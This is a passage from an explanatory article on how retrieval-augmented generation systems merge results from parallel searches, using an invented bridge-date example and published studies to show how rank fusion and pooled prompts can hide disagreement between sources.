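# How retrieval systems merge answers from parallel searches, and when merging hides disagreement between sources

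## Parallel retrieval branches and disagreement between sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages retrieved by a search. Many RAG systems run several searches, or several complete search-and-answer pipelines, on the same question at once and merge the results into one answer. The results can contradict one another, for example by giving different dates, numbers or recommendations. The merging step then largely determines whether the user learns of the disagreement.

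*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation" for a system with two parts, a retriever and a generator. The retriever searched Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, wrote the answer from the question and a small number of top-scoring passages. A language model working alone can draw only on model memory, meaning what it retains from training, and updating that memory requires training the model again. A text collection is easier to change, and a reader can look up the passage behind an answer. A system with retrieval still uses model memory, however. On the benchmark Natural Questions, the system correctly answered 11.8 percent of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.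 A system that can only copy text from the passages would have scored zero on those questions.

A RAG system cuts its documents into passages and indexes them before it receives any questions. In dense search, a neural network turns each passage and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The system multiplies the question's vector by each passage's vector (a dot product) to get a similarity score, then returns the passages with the highest scores. Keyword search matches the words themselves. Its standard formula, BM25, gives higher scores to passages that contain the question's words, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for passage length. After retrieval, the system combines the passages with the question, most simply by pasting them all into the prompt, and the model generates an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language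 Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) calls this stage retrieval fusion.

### Why systems branch

A branch is one of several searches or pipelines that run in parallel on the same question. Systems usually branch because any single search misses some relevant material. Dense search handles paraphrase well, while keyword search is often more reliable for proper names, identifiers and other rare words. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that the two methods fail in different cases, and they describe running both as a robust default. Running both requires a second index and a step that fuses the two rankings.

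Branches can also differ in the query. *Modular RAG* (Gao, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that use a language model to rewrite the user's question in several ways, then search with every version. This retrieves a wider range of documents but can dilute what the user meant, so some designers give the original wording extra weight. Other systems split a complicated question into sub-questions, send branches to different collections, or let each branch run its own retriever, prompt and model from start to finish.

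The risk of conflict differs between these uses. In *Beyond Pipelines*, Abbasi and Hooshmand (2026) recommend branching for questions with several parts that need material from several sources. Each branch then has a different job, and the results should fit together. When all the branches look for the same fact, their results are competing answers and can contradict each other. Tang and colleagues point out that a branching system runs every path its designer gave it and has no rule for deciding whether another search is needed. Unless the designer adds a later check, the merging step is the last place where the system could detect a conflict.

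### A bridge with two opening years

An invented example shows how quickly the evidence can become lopsided. Someone asks in what year a bridge opened. Passages A, B and C all give 1931, and the writers of B and C copied the year from A. Passage D, an archive record, gives 1934. Three branches search for the answer and return these ranked lists:

| Branch | First result | Second result | Third result |
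|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (1931) | B (1931) | C (1931) |
| 2 | B (1931) | A (1931) | C (1931) |
| 3 | D (1934) | A (1931) | C (1931) |

Eight of the nine places in these lists go to passages that give 1931. Once duplicates are removed, three passages support 1931 and one disagrees. The three trace back to a single source, so only two people looked into the matter independently, and they reached different answers. Competing answers backed by unequal numbers of passages are an example of evidence imbalance, which is large here even though each answer has only one independent source.

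The example doesn't establish which year is right. An archive record may be closer to the event than a web page, but it may also describe a different event, such as a ceremony held after traffic had begun. A careful answer based on this evidence would give both years and mention that the pages that give 1931 come from a single source.

### Where the branches meet

Merging, or fusion, is any step that combines the outputs of several branches into one list, prompt or answer. The rule or model that performs it is the aggregator. Systems differ in how much processing each branch does before merging, and the later the merge, the less of the original evidence the aggregator may receive.

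The system can first lose a passage when it merges the ranked lists. Each branch returns its search results in order, and a formula combines these orders into a single ranking before a language model reads any of the passages. Passages below the cut-off never reach the model. If the system keeps only the top two passages for the bridge question, the model sees D only if D ranks first or second.

A system can instead put the passages from all branches into one prompt and let the language model that writes the answer merge them. If the prompt includes D, the model's input contains both years, but the model may still write only one of them.

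A system can also merge branches by averaging word probabilities. A language model produces text in small steps, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The system can run the model once for each branch, average the probabilities and choose the next word from the average. If one branch has good support for 1934 and the others have 1931, the system prints one year with no sign that the branches disagreed. This approach needs access to the model's probabilities, which a provider may not expose.

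The last of the four points where branches can merge is the finished answer. Each branch writes its own reply, and the aggregator counts votes among the replies or passes them to another language model for synthesis. Gao and colleagues note that long replies may not fit into the synthesising model's input, and that designers therefore often have each reply summarised first. This adds another step at which a minority finding could be lost, since a summary keeps what its writer considers important. Researchers have also built methods that combine evidence inside the model's internal layers or write it into the model's weights, but separate branches most naturally meet at the four points above.

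### One document per branch

Many experiments on merging use branches much simpler than a full pipeline. Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of branching. In pre-retrieval branching, the system writes several queries and searches with each. In post-retrieval branching, it searches once and gives the model each retrieved document separately, so each branch is one document. Their example of post-retrieval branching is RePlug, which averages word probabilities across these single-document runs. Their step-by-step template for pre-retrieval branching also has the model generate a separate result for every document that each query finds.

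Systems can average probabilities or count votes across whole pipelines in the same way as across single documents, whether each probability or vote is based on one passage or ten. However, the conditions that make the result informative for single documents may not hold for pipelines.

With one document per branch, the bridge question produces four runs. If the model follows the passage in front of it, A, B and C yield 1931 and D yields 1934, so the aggregator receives a three-to-one split. With the three pipelines in the table, D shares branch 3 with A and C, so the model in that branch has to deal with the conflict before any merging begins. If it settles on 1931, the aggregator receives three identical answers, which hide the disagreement between the documents in branch 3.

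A second difference is that separate pipelines often find the same popular page, whereas post-retrieval branching normally uses each document once. Passage A appears in all three branches, so it can influence three votes. Branches that search with different wordings may also answer slightly different questions, such as when construction of the bridge finished, so their answers can differ without conflicting. Single-document experiments are therefore good evidence about how an averaging or voting rule behaves, but weaker evidence about how often such a rule hides disagreement in a system of complete pipelines.

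### Which conflicts an answer should report

A system that mentioned every discrepancy would be tiresome to use and sometimes misleading. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that the right response depends on why the sources differ. They built CONFLICTS, a collection of 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each, and sorted the questions into five types.

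| Type | Example | Answer it calls for | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page dates the *Titanic*'s departure to 10 April 1912, another to April 1912 | One direct answer, with no alternatives or expressions of doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Whether public transport beats driving depends on the city | A combination of the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
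| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Sources disagree on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes | A neutral summary that makes the disagreement explicit | 115 |
| Outdated information | Pages of different ages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | The most recent figure; older figures are optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a television season | An answer from reliable sources that disregards the wrong one | 5 |

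For the last two types, a good answer leaves out the outdated or incorrect source. A reader who wants the current number of countries gains little from a list of outdated totals, and an answer shouldn't give a plain error the same weight as the correct information. But where experts or studies disagree, leaving out one side would mislead the reader. In the researchers' tests, language models often failed to give the kind of answer that the type of conflict called for.

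Sources are complementary if one person could reasonably accept all their answers together, and conflicting if not. Short extracts can make compatible answers look contradictory. When Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first" came, the previews on the results page gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of the first cars, so the researchers worked from longer extracts. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each question independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. As an optional aid, the annotators saw an answer that a language model had generated from each search result separately. This aid is in effect a set of one-document branches without an aggregator, which makes disagreement easy to spot.

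Cattan and colleagues describe 297 of the 458 questions in the table, or 65 percent, as conflicting, but that total includes cases of complementary information. Counting only questions for which two or more retrieved passages support incompatible answers gives 182, or about 40 percent. Neither percentage estimates how common conflicts are in everyday searching, because the researchers chose questions from datasets likely to produce them. Much research on false information relies on texts that researchers have altered on purpose, but in this collection of real search results, misinformation was rare, with only five cases. The researchers suggest that search engines already rank such pages lower.

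The bridge example could fit several rows of the table. If A contains a mistake that B and C repeated, it is misinformation. If traffic started in 1931 and an official opening followed in 1934, the two years are complementary. If historians have never agreed on the date, the example belongs under conflicting opinions, where Cattan and colleagues also place a lack of historical consensus. The four passages do not contain enough information to choose among these explanations, which is a reason to report both years.

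### Suppression, resolution and unsupported synthesis

When a system gives a single account of conflicting sources, it may suppress the conflict or resolve it. Conflict suppression means giving one answer without mentioning that retrieved sources support another and without stating a reason for rejecting it. For example, a system suppresses the conflict if it answers "The bridge opened in 1931" when its search results also included a source that gives 1934. Conflict resolution means choosing between the sources for a stated reason, such as their date or reliability, as in "The bridge opened in 1934 according to an archive record; the pages that give 1931 all rely on one account." The choice may be wrong, but the reader can examine the reason and look for better evidence.

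An answer that suppresses a conflict between sources hides it from the reader, but the answer can still be correct. Cattan and colleagues approve of a reply that gives only the right release date and doesn't mention the page with the wrong one. But a reader cannot tell this reply from one in which the system dropped the better source. That hardly matters for a television release date, but it could matter a great deal for a drug dose.

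Unsupported synthesis is a merged statement that no single source supports and that does not follow from the sources together. It can sound natural, as one reply in the CONFLICTS study shows. The fifth season of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017 and ended on 30 May, but one web page wrongly gave the May date as the release. The model wrote that the season premiered in April and was released in May. It cited a source for each date but made up the distinction between a premiere and a later release. A system could make the same mistake about the bridge by writing that it opened to traffic in 1931 and was officially inaugurated in 1934. That might be true, but nothing in A, B, C or D supports it.

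The method of merging can produce such hybrids by itself. Lewis and colleagues compared two ways of combining probabilities from several documents. The first multiplies the probabilities of the successive words given a single document, then adds the weighted results across documents. The second adds across documents at every word and multiplies afterwards, so different documents can supply different words, which can be useful. When the second version wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one document had the most influence at the start of one novel's title, and a different document at the start of another's. The model could complete each title from memory once it had begun.

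Suppose that A gave the full date 4 May 1931 and D gave 12 June 1934, that each had a weight of one half, and that the model always copied the day and the year from its passage. If the model holds one document fixed for the whole answer, each of these dates has a probability of one half, and 4 May 1934 has a probability of zero. If it mixes the documents word by word, "4 May" has a probability of one half and "1934" then has a probability of one half, so 4 May 1934, which neither document gives, has a probability of one quarter, the same as each of the dates the documents do give.

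### Ignoring, avoiding and resolving conflicts in databases

Database researchers faced a version of this problem long before language models. When a company merges two customer files, or a website combines two film catalogues, the same field may hold different values. *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System* (Bleiholder and Naumann, 2006) gives the example of the film *Snatch*, whose production year is 2000 in one table and 1999 in the other. The paper describes three ways a system can handle such conflicts. It can ignore them and make no decision, avoid them by applying a general policy without weighing the values in each case, or resolve them by examining the competing values, or information about them, before deciding.

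The strategies have memorable names. Applied to the four bridge passages as if they were four database entries, they give quite different results:

| Strategy | Attitude | Rule | Result for the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass it on | Ignoring | Hand every value to the user | 1931 and 1934 |
| No gossiping | Avoiding | Report only what is consistent | No year |
| Trust your friends | Avoiding | Always prefer a chosen source | 1934, if the archive is that source |
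| Cry with the wolves | Resolving | Take the most common value | 1931 |
| Roll the dice | Resolving | Pick a value at random | Either year |
| Meet in the middle | Resolving | Find a compromise, such as the average | 1931.75, or roughly 1932 |
| Keep up to date | Resolving | Take the most recent value | Depends on the dates of the passages |

The labels do not match suppression and resolution as defined above. "Pass it on" is classed as ignoring a conflict, yet it shows the user both years and suppresses neither. "Cry with the wolves" is classed as resolving, yet a system that prints only the winning year suppresses the other. "No gossiping" resembles abstention, in which a system declines to answer because the evidence is missing or contradictory. "Meet in the middle" is the numerical form of unsupported synthesis. Bleiholder and Naumann observe that users can usually trace a value to its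 origin when a strategy picks an existing one, but often cannot when it creates a new one.

Databases also have an advantage over RAG systems. Before merging, the software has already established which columns mean the same thing and which records describe the same object, so two different values in one field really do conflict. A RAG system receives unstructured text and must determine whether two passages concern the same bridge and the same kind of opening. The Toyota dates show how easily that goes wrong.

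Simple rules fail in both settings when sources copy from one another. *Data Fusion*, Dong and Naumann's tutorial on this line of database research, gives an example with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is fully correct. The third is out of date, and the fourth and fifth copied all or part of their data from it. For the researcher Alon Halevy, two sources list Google and three list the University of Washington, so a majority vote picks the outdated employer. Without the two copies, Google wins by two to one. For Michael Carey, the outdated entry again wins, with three votes against one each for two other entries, and removing the copies leaves a three-way tie.

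Dong and Naumann describe methods that estimate how accurate each source is and which sources depend on one another, then use both estimates to choose a value. In the bridge example, discounting the copies would turn a three-to-one majority into a tie. The tie would not establish the year, but the system could no longer justify 1931 by the number of pages that give it.

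## Merging search results by rank: reciprocal rank fusion

RAG-Fusion is a well-known design in which a language model rewrites the user's question into several search queries. The system runs each query separately and merges the ranked result lists with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion (RRF). Rackauckas (2024), in *RAG-Fusion*, describes a chatbot built this way for the chip maker Infineon, whose engineers and sales staff had to find product facts in documents hundreds of pages long. From the request "Tell me about MEMs microphones", the model might write one query about how the microphones work, another about their advantages and a third asking for recommended models. The chatbot then gave the merged passages, the original question and the rewritten queries to the language model, which wrote the answer.

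Rackauckas judged RAG-Fusion's answers by hand and found them accurate and comprehensive, although some strayed off topic when a rewritten query had drifted from the original. In ten timed runs of one query, RAG-Fusion averaged 34.6 seconds and an ordinary RAG chatbot averaged 19.5.

According to *Evaluating RAG-Fusion with RAGElo* (2024), rewording the question makes relevant passages more likely to reach the prompt, while irrelevant passages that only one query retrieves drop out. But the formula cannot distinguish irrelevant passages from relevant ones when only one query retrieves them.

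### The formula

Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed RRF for combining the rankings of different search systems. Each passage *d* receives a score:

score(*d*) = sum over lists of 1 / (*k* + rank of *d* in that list)

The top result has rank 1, and *k* is a constant, usually 60. With *k* at 60, a passage gets 1/61 of a point (0.0164) for first place in a list and 1/70 (0.0143) for tenth. The system adds up each passage's points and sorts the passages by their totals.

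The formula uses ranks because raw scores from different search methods are not comparable. A BM25 score and a similarity between two vectors have different scales, so adding them directly could let one method dominate because of its scale alone. Ranks need no calibration or training. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), a description of a biomedical question-answering system, reports that RRF consistently beat a weighted sum of scores when the system combined different rerankers. However, ranks discard the margins between scores, so a passage that comes first by a wide margin gets the same 1/61 as one that barely comes first. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) also tests adding the raw scores, which preserves these margins.

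Cormack and colleagues chose *k* in a pilot experiment that merged the rankings of 30 configurations of one search engine. Mean average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, was 0.2072 when *k* was 0, 0.2145 when it was 60, and 0.2098 when it was 500. They concluded that 60 was close to the best value but the choice was not critical. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026) calls 60 the industry standard.

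A large *k* shrinks the score difference between high and low ranks, which Cormack and colleagues intended as protection against "outlier systems" that rank a poor document highly. It also makes appearing in several lists far more valuable than ranking first in one. With *k* at 60, a passage that ranks 61st in two lists scores 2/121, slightly more than a passage that ranks first in one list and appears in no others. If each branch returns fifty or fewer results, every passage found by two branches outranks every passage found by only one.

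### How the bridge evidence disappears

Applying the formula to the three lists in the bridge example, where D is the archive record, produces these scores:

| Passage | Year | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1931 | 1/61 | 1/62 | 1/62 | 0.0487 |
| C | 1931 | 1/63 | 1/63 | 1/63 | 0.0476 |
| B | 1931 | 1/62 | 1/61 | absent | 0.0325 |
| D | 1934 | absent | absent | 1/61 | 0.0164 |

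If the system keeps three passages, it removes D, although branch 3 ranked D first. C comes last in every list but scores almost three times as much as D. D comes last in the merged list at any positive value of the constant *k*, and ties with C for third place at *k* = 0.

D is lost before any language model reads the evidence. The prompt then contains three passages that all give 1931, so a model instructed to report disagreements will find none there. The model could mention 1934 only from memory, and the system could recover D only by searching again or returning to the original lists.

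Part of the problem comes from using the formula on short lists. Cormack and colleagues defined it for rankings that cover every document, so no document was absent. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), which describes a memory system for AI agents, presents it as an advantage that an item missing from a list gets no points from that list rather than a penalty. But the other passages still gain points from that list. If each branch had ranked all four bridge passages, D would have come fourth in branches 1 and 2, and its total would have risen to 0.04764. C would have stayed at 0.04762, so D would have taken third place. One unrelated page between C and D in either branch would have reversed that result.

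### Ways to keep the minority passage

Designers can change the lists, the formula or the cut-off. In the bridge example, most of these changes keep D in the results, but each depends on a condition that may not hold in other cases.

| Change | Passages that reach the model | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse copies | A and D | The software recognises B and C as copies |
| Drop branch 2 as a repeat search | A, C and D | The queries in branches 1 and 2 are nearly the same |
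| Keep four passages | A, C, B and D | No other passage outranks D |
| Reserve a place for each branch | A, B and D | There are at least as many places as branches |
| Count branch 3 double | A, C and D | The designer knows which branch to favour |
| Rerank before the cut-off | Depends on the reranker | D is among the passages it scores |

Collapsing copies addresses the evidence imbalance most directly. If the system treats A, B and C as one item, D ranks second and is kept even with a cut-off of two. *IteraSim RAG* (Kumar, 2026), an assistant for setting up fluid-dynamics simulations, collapses passages that share their first 120 characters. This catches repeated boilerplate but could miss B and C, which copy only a year from A and may open with different words.

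Kumar also reranks the merged list with maximal marginal relevance, which lowers a passage's score if it resembles passages already selected. Without this step, near-duplicates from the same tutorial filled the list, and a score based mainly on how many expected technical terms the passages contained fell from 75.6 to 65.0 percent on 30 test queries. But penalizing similarity could also hide a conflict between sources. "The bridge opened in 1934" closely resembles "The bridge opened in 1931", so the system might reject D as redundant.

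Repeated searches inflate a passage's score, as copied pages do. *DetouR* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search up to six times for questions whose answers require several linked pages. The system merged the lists and gave ten passages to the model that wrote the answer. Under RRF, the share of questions for which those ten included every necessary page peaked after two or three searches and then fell, by 10.9 percentage points for one agent. About a quarter of follow-up queries nearly repeated an earlier one. When the researchers left out the lists from those near-repeats, the drop shrank to 0.3 points. In the bridge example, leaving out branch 2 puts D just above B, with scores of 0.0164 and 0.0161.

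A longer cut-off is simpler, but it requires a longer prompt and could still leave out D. If ten pages repeated 1931 in two or more branches, D would rank eleventh. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) kept the whole top ten from both BM25 and a newer search method, up to 20 passages in total, so it necessarily preserved every relevant passage in BM25's top ten.

Round-robin merging reserves a share of a fixed number of places for each branch. It takes the first result from each list, then the second from each, and skips duplicates. In the bridge example, it selects A, B and D. Chen and colleagues found that for 18.6 percent of questions on the 2Wiki benchmark and 13.9 percent on HotpotQA, RRF excluded a necessary page that round-robin kept. Averaged over four agents, round-robin supplied every necessary page for 59.3 percent of 2Wiki questions, compared with 50.5 percent for RRF. The share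 of exactly correct answers differed much less, at 31.6 percent for round-robin and 30.1 percent for RRF.

Irankhah and Arif got the opposite result when they merged two lists for a single query. They counted the questions for which BM25 had found a relevant passage but the final top ten contained none. On Natural Questions, replacing BM25 with the search model BGE lost 97 of BM25's 1,600 successes. Alternating between the two lists lost 48, and RRF lost 23. RRF lost fewer than alternation in all nine combinations of dataset and search method. The different measures probably explain much of the contrast. Irankhah and Arif required only one relevant passage, and agreement between two search methods is a good clue to relevance. Chen and colleagues required every necessary page, including those that only one search found. Reporting a conflict is more like the task in *DetouR*, because the model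 needs a passage from each side. But the missing pages in that task were links in a chain of facts and did not contradict the others.

Reserved places also let in irrelevant results. If branch 3 had retrieved passages about a different bridge, its top result would still take a place that RRF would have given to a better passage.

Weighted RRF multiplies each list's points by a chosen weight. Doubling branch 3's weight raises D's score to 0.0328, just above B's 0.0325. With only two places available, D would need a weight above 61, because the extra weight also raises A and C, which are in the same list. Many systems set weights by search method. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (2026), for example, gives 0.50 to vector search, 0.35 to keyword search and 0.15 to a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Such weights would put D at a disadvantage if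 it came from the method with the lowest weight.

*PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) instead gives more weight to queries for reasons not to carry out a user's request, such as a friend's shellfish allergy when the user wants to book a seafood restaurant. This is close to searching separately for contradicting evidence, although the conflicts are between a request and stored facts. Removing the planning step that guides these queries lowered the success rate on requests with such conflicts from 59.2 to 54.2 percent, but the experiment did not test the weights by themselves.

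Reranking uses another model to score passages after the merge, often a cross-encoder, which reads the question and a passage together. It can raise D's rank only if D is among the passages it scores. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that keeps 200 merged candidates, reranks the top 100 and returns ten, which leaves ample room for a minority passage. The hybrid system with the knowledge graph reranks only 12 and bases 35 percent of the final score on RRF, expressly to protect evidence on which several searches agreed. That weighting would count against D a second time. Even a good relevance score doesn't measure whether a passage adds a different answer, so a reranker could still place three pages that give 1931 above the archive record.

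### Two tests of fusion in 2026

Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, tested fusion at Dell Technologies under the constraints of a working support system. They generated 115 questions from known articles in the company's knowledge base. The baseline searched with the original question, reranked the results and kept ten passages. The fusion version also searched with one rewritten query, reranked each list separately, merged the two with RRF and kept ten passages. They tried three prompts for rewriting the query and checked whether the final ten passages included any from the correct article.

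| Rewriting prompt | Correct article in top 10, baseline | Correct article in top 10, fusion | Top 3, baseline | Top 3, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 46.1% | 36.5% | 40.9% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 44.3% | 36.5% | 40.9% |

The top-ten losses amount to four, five and seven questions. None of the top-three gains was statistically significant, and the researchers did not test the top-ten losses. Medrano and colleagues conclude that fusion found more relevant material at first but that reranking and truncation largely cancelled the gain. Their tables support the first half only indirectly, because they show that the two searches together returned 13 to 15 distinct passages but not how often this larger pool contained the correct article. Reranking the top ten merged passages with the original question did not change the top-ten figures, since a reranker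 cannot restore a passage that the system has already cut. Average retrieval time rose from 54.6 to 66.0 seconds.

A much larger comparison, *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (Rathi, Chawla and Andreopoulos, September 2026), also found no benefit. It tested six retrieval strategies on 19,484 questions generated from scientific papers, searching 463,971 papers. Every strategy gave at most three papers to the same language model. The fusion strategy searched with three rewritten queries, took five results from each and merged them with *k* at 60. For questions about the problem a paper addressed, it placed the correct paper in the top three 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 46.3 percent for one search with the original question. For questions about methods, the figures were 44.2 and 46.8 percent.

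The merging formula may not have caused most of that loss. A single rewritten query with no fusion scored only 39.7 percent on the problem questions, and the fusion strategy normally left out the original wording. Rewriting one query and then reranking ten candidates did better than the baseline, scoring 47.5 percent for problems and 52.8 percent for methods. Rathi and colleagues did not test reranking after fusion, so their result does not show whether it would have fixed the merged lists.

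In other collections, rewriting queries can help a great deal. When Kumar turned off the extra queries in the simulation assistant, its retrieval score fell from 75.6 to 25.9 percent. Users of that system often describe problems in words that the technical documentation does not use, so additional phrasings help more.

Neither the Dell study nor the September comparison measured whether merging hid disagreement between sources. Both paired each question with a known source and checked whether that source survived, so a system could score perfectly even if it deleted every source that contradicted the known one. Medrano and colleagues mention that rewritten queries brought in "partially conflicting guidance", but they treat it as a possible cause of ranking errors and do not count how often it disappeared. Rathi and colleagues also used a language model to grade the answers, but they gave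 it only the question and the answer, so it could not detect whether the answer had left out a conflicting paper.

*KEEP-Bench* (2026) tests context compression, the shortening of retrieved text before a model reads it, on collections in which many passages support a dominant claim and exactly one sentence supports each minority claim. A fusion experiment could adapt this design by placing that sentence in a passage that only one of the parallel searches finds, then recording how often the passage falls below the cut-off.

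## Putting all passages in one prompt: which side the model takes

If the archive record remains after the ranked lists are merged, most RAG systems put it into a pooled prompt, which holds the passages from all branches. The model that writes the answer then merges them. No formula gives a weight to 1931 or 1934, and an observer can't easily tell why the model chose one year over the other.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) calls the number of returned records "presentation multiplicity" and the number of independent origins behind them "epistemic multiplicity". For the bridge, presentation multiplicity is nine, or four without duplicates, and epistemic multiplicity is two. A careful reader would weigh the evidence by epistemic multiplicity, and several experiments have tested whether language models do the same.

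### GroupQA's contested questions

One of these experiments uses GroupQA, a dataset that Naphade introduced in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026). It contains 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions on 95 topics, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", and 15,058 documents that support one answer or the other. GPT-4o wrote the questions. Naphade turned each one into two opposite statements, searched Google for both and collected the top ten results for each. This amounts to running two parallel searches and putting their results in one prompt, except that ordinary parallel searches are not designed to find both sides.

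Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each document as supporting yes, supporting no or neutral, and their labels had to match. Naphade discarded the neutral documents and then the 313 questions that lacked a document on one side. In a manual check of 100 documents, 99 percent of the labels were right. Software then cut each page down to the paragraph closest in meaning to the question, so a "document" in GroupQA is a passage of about 384 words. The average question has 4.5 passages for yes and 4.7 for no.

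The labelling models also rated the evidence in three quarters of the passages as weak. One passage labelled "no" on whether diamond mining helps local economies is just an entry from a reference list. A passage can therefore count towards one side without giving the model much reason to take that side.

### What changed the models' answers

Naphade first asked each model the questions without documents, to get its answer from memory, and then asked again with documents in the prompt. One measure is the shift in the probability the model assigns to "yes". Another is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes between yes and no. A rise from 0.60 to 0.95 is a shift of 0.35 but doesn't flip the answer, whereas a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 does.

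With the full mixture of documents, the four models flipped between 10 and 22 percent of their answers. Naphade then ran a more demanding test on a random subset of 200 questions, using only documents that opposed the model's original answer and adding them one at a time, up to ten. In one version every document came from a different page, and in the other they were all GPT-4o's paraphrases of a single page.

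| Model | Flips, all documents | Flips, distinct opposing documents | Flips, paraphrases of one opposing document | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

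Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents did in all four models, although ten rewordings of a page contain no more evidence than the page itself. Among the answers that flipped, it took fewer distinct documents than paraphrases on average to flip one (last two columns). For Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents flipped more answers when the prompt held only one or two documents, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

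Repetition may not explain the whole difference. A set of distinct web passages is likely to include some that barely argue for anything, while GPT-4o's paraphrases all restate one argument in fluent prose. Naphade gives no margins of error for these rates. Llama-3.1-70B's gap of 6.9 percentage points is about 14 questions in 200. The consistent direction across four models is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

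Larger models generally shifted their answers less when they received documents. Naphade measured the average shift in ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and fitted a curve that falls from 0.18 for the smallest to about 0.12 for the largest. Size explained a little under half of the variation. A separate figure for Llama-3.1-70B, an average shift of only 0.0074, is hard to reconcile with that curve or with a flip rate of 12.1 percent. The 0.0074 figure may understate how far individual answers moved, because it nearly equals the change in the model's average probability of "yes" (from 0.681 to 0.688), in which shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

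A model that is less likely to change its answer in response to retrieved passages is harder to mislead with repeated text, but also harder to correct. If it had learned the wrong year for a real bridge, a good archive record might not change its answer.

### Order and explicit conflict

Naphade tested the effect of order by giving the models equal evidence for both sides and changing only which side came first. All the models were more likely to keep their original answer when the evidence supporting it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5 percent. This matters for a system that adds passages to the prompt in the order of a merged ranking, and reciprocal rank fusion would also place repeated material earlier. However, the effect is small, and other experiments have not found that earlier passages always have the advantage.

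The composition of the prompt mattered more. In another test, Naphade started the prompt with one document for yes and one for no, then added more documents on one side. The models now needed more documents to change their answers, and flip rates fell substantially. Additional paraphrases lost influence sooner. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents consistently kept more influence than paraphrases, but in the smaller models paraphrases were sometimes still stronger.

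The result is a second reason to protect a minority passage during ranking. When rank fusion drops the archive record, the prompt loses both the evidence for 1934 and the contradiction that would have weakened the effect of repeating 1931. Naphade similarly recommends that systems deliberately retrieve dissenting documents, remove duplicates and randomise the order of passages.

### Naming a document and using it

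A system could ask the model which passage its answer depended on, but the reply may be unreliable. Naphade removed one document at a time and measured how much the probability of "yes" changed compared with when the model had all the documents. The most influential document was the one whose removal changed the probability most. When Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would have the most impact, it named that document only 26 percent of the time on a sample of 200 questions.

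With about nine documents per question, random guessing would be right roughly 11 percent of the time, so the model's replies contained some information. Some misses may also be near-ties, because several documents can have almost the same small influence. Even so, a model's claim that a passage was decisive is weak evidence of what determined its answer.

Models did much better at describing the documents. When Naphade asked for each document's stance, the models detected a conflict in at least 89.8 percent of cases and assigned the correct stance at least 76.2 percent of the time. Evidently, repetition can still sway a model's answer when the model detects a conflict. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar gap in medicine, where a model can recognise that several papers report the same trial and still give them too much credit.

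On GroupQA, asking models to reason step by step changed the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. But Naphade asked for this reasoning only after the models had given a first answer, so this is a weak test of models that reason before answering.

### Three incompatible statements in a long text

GroupQA shows which side a model takes, but its yes-or-no format doesn't let the model say that the sources disagree. *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack* (Kurfalı and Östling, 2025) lets models answer freely. It adapts a standard test in which a model must find one fact (the needle) hidden in a long text (the haystack). This version hides three incompatible statements in about 5,000 words from Wikipedia. For the question "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?", the text gives the answers Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith. All the names are invented, so the model can't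 answer from memory and no answer is correct.

Kurfalı's 2026 presentation *Conflict Blindness* used 1,764 different texts, which varied in how often each statement appeared (once, twice or five times), the order of the statements, their place in the text, the subject of the question and whether the surrounding article was on a related topic. The study compared the probabilities that eight open models gave to the three names and also had these models write answers. It tested two small OpenAI models on written answers only.

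Nearly every model was more likely to select a statement that was repeated, but the size of the effect varied widely. In the baseline arrangement, appearing five times multiplied a statement's odds of selection by 63 for Llama-3.1-8B and by 2.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. If the three names were otherwise equally likely, the repeated name would be selected 97 percent of the time by the smaller model and 54 percent by the larger one. The effect on the larger model was much stronger in its written answers, where the multiplier was 138 among answers that gave a single name.

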